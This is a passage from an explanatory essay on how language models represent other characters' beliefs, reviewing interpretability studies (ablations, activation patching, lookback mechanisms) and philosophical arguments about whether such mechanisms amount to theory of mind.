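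The human evidence is less clear-cut than this contrast suggests. According to *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, one study found that the medial prefrontal cortex responded as much to stories about a person's appearance as to stories about a person's thoughts. The same paper reports that other researchers have linked the temporoparietal junction to perspectives that are not mental. According to *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT*, Perner and Leekam argue that part of the left temporoparietal junction responds specifically to differences in perspective.

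The methods also differ. The studies of people subtract brain activity for photographs from brain activity for beliefs, which cancels whatever the two have in common. They would therefore miss a general check for outdated records even if people had one. Sahin and colleagues instead looked for what the tasks share, so people and models may be more alike than the two sets of results suggest.

A scan also shows where activity differs, but not whether the answer depends on it. In a model, researchers can test this by switching parts off. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories to find the units in 11 language models that responded most strongly to beliefs. The researchers then set the top 1 per cent to zero. This did not reliably lower scores on three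 theory-of-mind tests more than switching off random units or the least responsive ones. Switching off units chosen using hard arithmetic lowered the scores more.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had more success with the same approach, using 20 models and a much larger and more varied set of stories. Switching off the units they identified lowered scores on theory-of-mind tasks slightly more than switching off control units did. It also lowered scores on tasks that require understanding what a speaker means, such as recognising irony. But in the models they checked, it had a similar effect on keeping track of objects, so these units don't seem to be specific to reasoning about minds either.

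### Whose record is it?

A signal that a record is out of date is not enough when a story has several characters, because the model also has to know whose record to consult. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, investigated this in Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model seems to proceed as follows:

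1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the labels of the character and container that go with it.
3. It matches the labels for "Carla" and "cup" in the question with the stored ones, and retrieves the label of the drink, "second".
4. It uses that label to fetch the word "coffee".

The best evidence for this is a surprising wrong answer. The researchers patched in activity from another story, where Carla came first and had tea. When they patched the last few layers, the model answered "tea", as we would expect if they had copied the answer across. But when they patched somewhat earlier layers, it answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The activity in those layers must have represented something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

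When a story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model adds another label, which lets it use Carla's actions to answer questions about Bob. This resembles the four-rule program's separate records for Sally and Anne, although nobody wrote the rules for Llama. However, no character in these stories has a false belief. Each character either knows what is in a container or doesn't, in which case the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown". The story also states who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to work it out. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms work together, with one signal selecting the old or the current value and a lookup of this kind fetching it.

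Language models seem to handle beliefs in the same way as other contexts in which a flower can have a different colour from its real one, such as a portrait, a memory or a hypothetical situation. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied three models with about 3 billion parameters each. They found a small part of the internal activity that controlled which colour the model gave for one kind of context, and then used it on the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random choice and 1 is full control, it scored between 0.71 and 0.89, depending on the model.

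Their companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, shows how easily such evidence can mislead. The prompts were of the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." From a model's activity at each colour word, a simple classifier could tell without error whether the colour was Anna's belief or the real one. But the part of that activity that controlled the answer did not distinguish belief from reality, and changing it affected answers about reality roughly as much as answers about Anna's belief. The model made the distinction later, while processing the question. Millière and Rathkopf warn that information researchers can read from a network may contribute little to what the network does.

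### Only a check for outdated records?

One way to read the results from Qwen is that the model has no theory of mind, only a general check for outdated records. Knowing that a copied list keeps its old contents doesn't require understanding minds. If the model treats Alice the same way, it understands nothing about her that it doesn't also "understand" about a photograph. Unlike photographs, people can hear news, draw conclusions and act on mistaken beliefs, and the check doesn't reflect any of this.

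On the other reading, the model's theory of mind in this task is built from general-purpose parts. To say where Alice will go, the model has to work out that her information about the truck is out of date and retrieve that information. That amounts to attributing a belief to her, even if the model also uses the same parts to handle lists. People also use the same memory and knowledge of language to answer questions about beliefs and about photographs, and we don't conclude that they never attribute beliefs.

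The experiment leaves out a step that matters to this disagreement, because the researchers compared heads only at the last token of each prompt, when the model was about to answer. By then, the model had already processed the text saying that Alice had driven away, and could have inferred that she would not know about the move. For a photograph, it only has to determine whether the picture came first, and for a list, whether the program made a copy. Inferring what someone could have seen is the part of the task most closely related to minds, and it may rely on a more specialised mechanism. Sahin and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out mechanisms specific to beliefs.

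*Deflating Deflationism* argues that a mechanical explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the mechanical one is better. We don't usually think they compete when we explain what people think. An account of someone's neurons may describe how they came to think Alice was mistaken, so it doesn't show that they never thought so. Similarly, detecting an outdated record and retrieving its contents may be how Qwen attributes a belief. The explanations compete only if attributing beliefs requires something that the mechanism lacks, and we would have to argue for that separately.

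The other condition is closer to being met. Grzankowski and colleagues object that "it just predicts the next token" would fit any answer a model gave, whereas saying that it has theory of mind at least predicts success on other tasks. The outdated-records explanation is much more informative than the usual mechanical ones. It predicted that a signal from photographs would change answers about beliefs, which nobody would have guessed just from being told that the model has theory of mind. But it covers only one type of question, so it doesn't predict whether Qwen could infer what Alice wants from where she drives.

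Denying that Qwen's method counts just because it isn't the human one would be an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model lacks real competence. In their example, a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different one, whereas a model with only a lookup table cannot. They also argue for describing competence at the level of the algorithm. If the definition included the biological details, it would rule out every computer before any experiment was run.

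This seems right, and it means that Qwen does not need its own version of the temporoparietal junction. But the verdict then depends on how general Qwen's method is, which these experiments hardly tested. They used three basic stories, each with one change and two possible answers. With only two places, a signal that means "use the old one" is enough to pick out the right answer. If the truck moved twice, and Alice last saw it in the first place and Bob in the second, both would be out of date but would go to different streets. A model with only a general check would confuse them, while one that could also tell whose record was whose, as Llama seems to, might not. Sahin and colleagues propose tests with more places and with separate records for Alice and Bob, as well as a story in which Alice sees an object move and then hears, wrongly, that it is back where it was.

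The same methods could help explain failures. When a model gives a wrong answer about a transparent bag, we usually can't tell whether it lacks the ability or has it but didn't show it on the test. If its heads correctly signalled that Sam's belief was up to date, the error would lie in a later step, such as retrieving the answer. If they signalled a false belief, the model would have gone wrong earlier, perhaps in working out what Sam could see. Sahin and colleagues have not yet tried their method on the more varied stories that models tend to get wrong.

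It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the best models of late 2026, which are much larger and more capable than Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. Prakash and colleagues did find similar lookups in Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, but outsiders cannot patch the heads of a closed model. A model that reasons in writing could also write early on that Alice never saw the truck move, and then take its answer from that text. Patching at the last token might then show only how the model uses the text, so researchers would also have to study how the model produced it.
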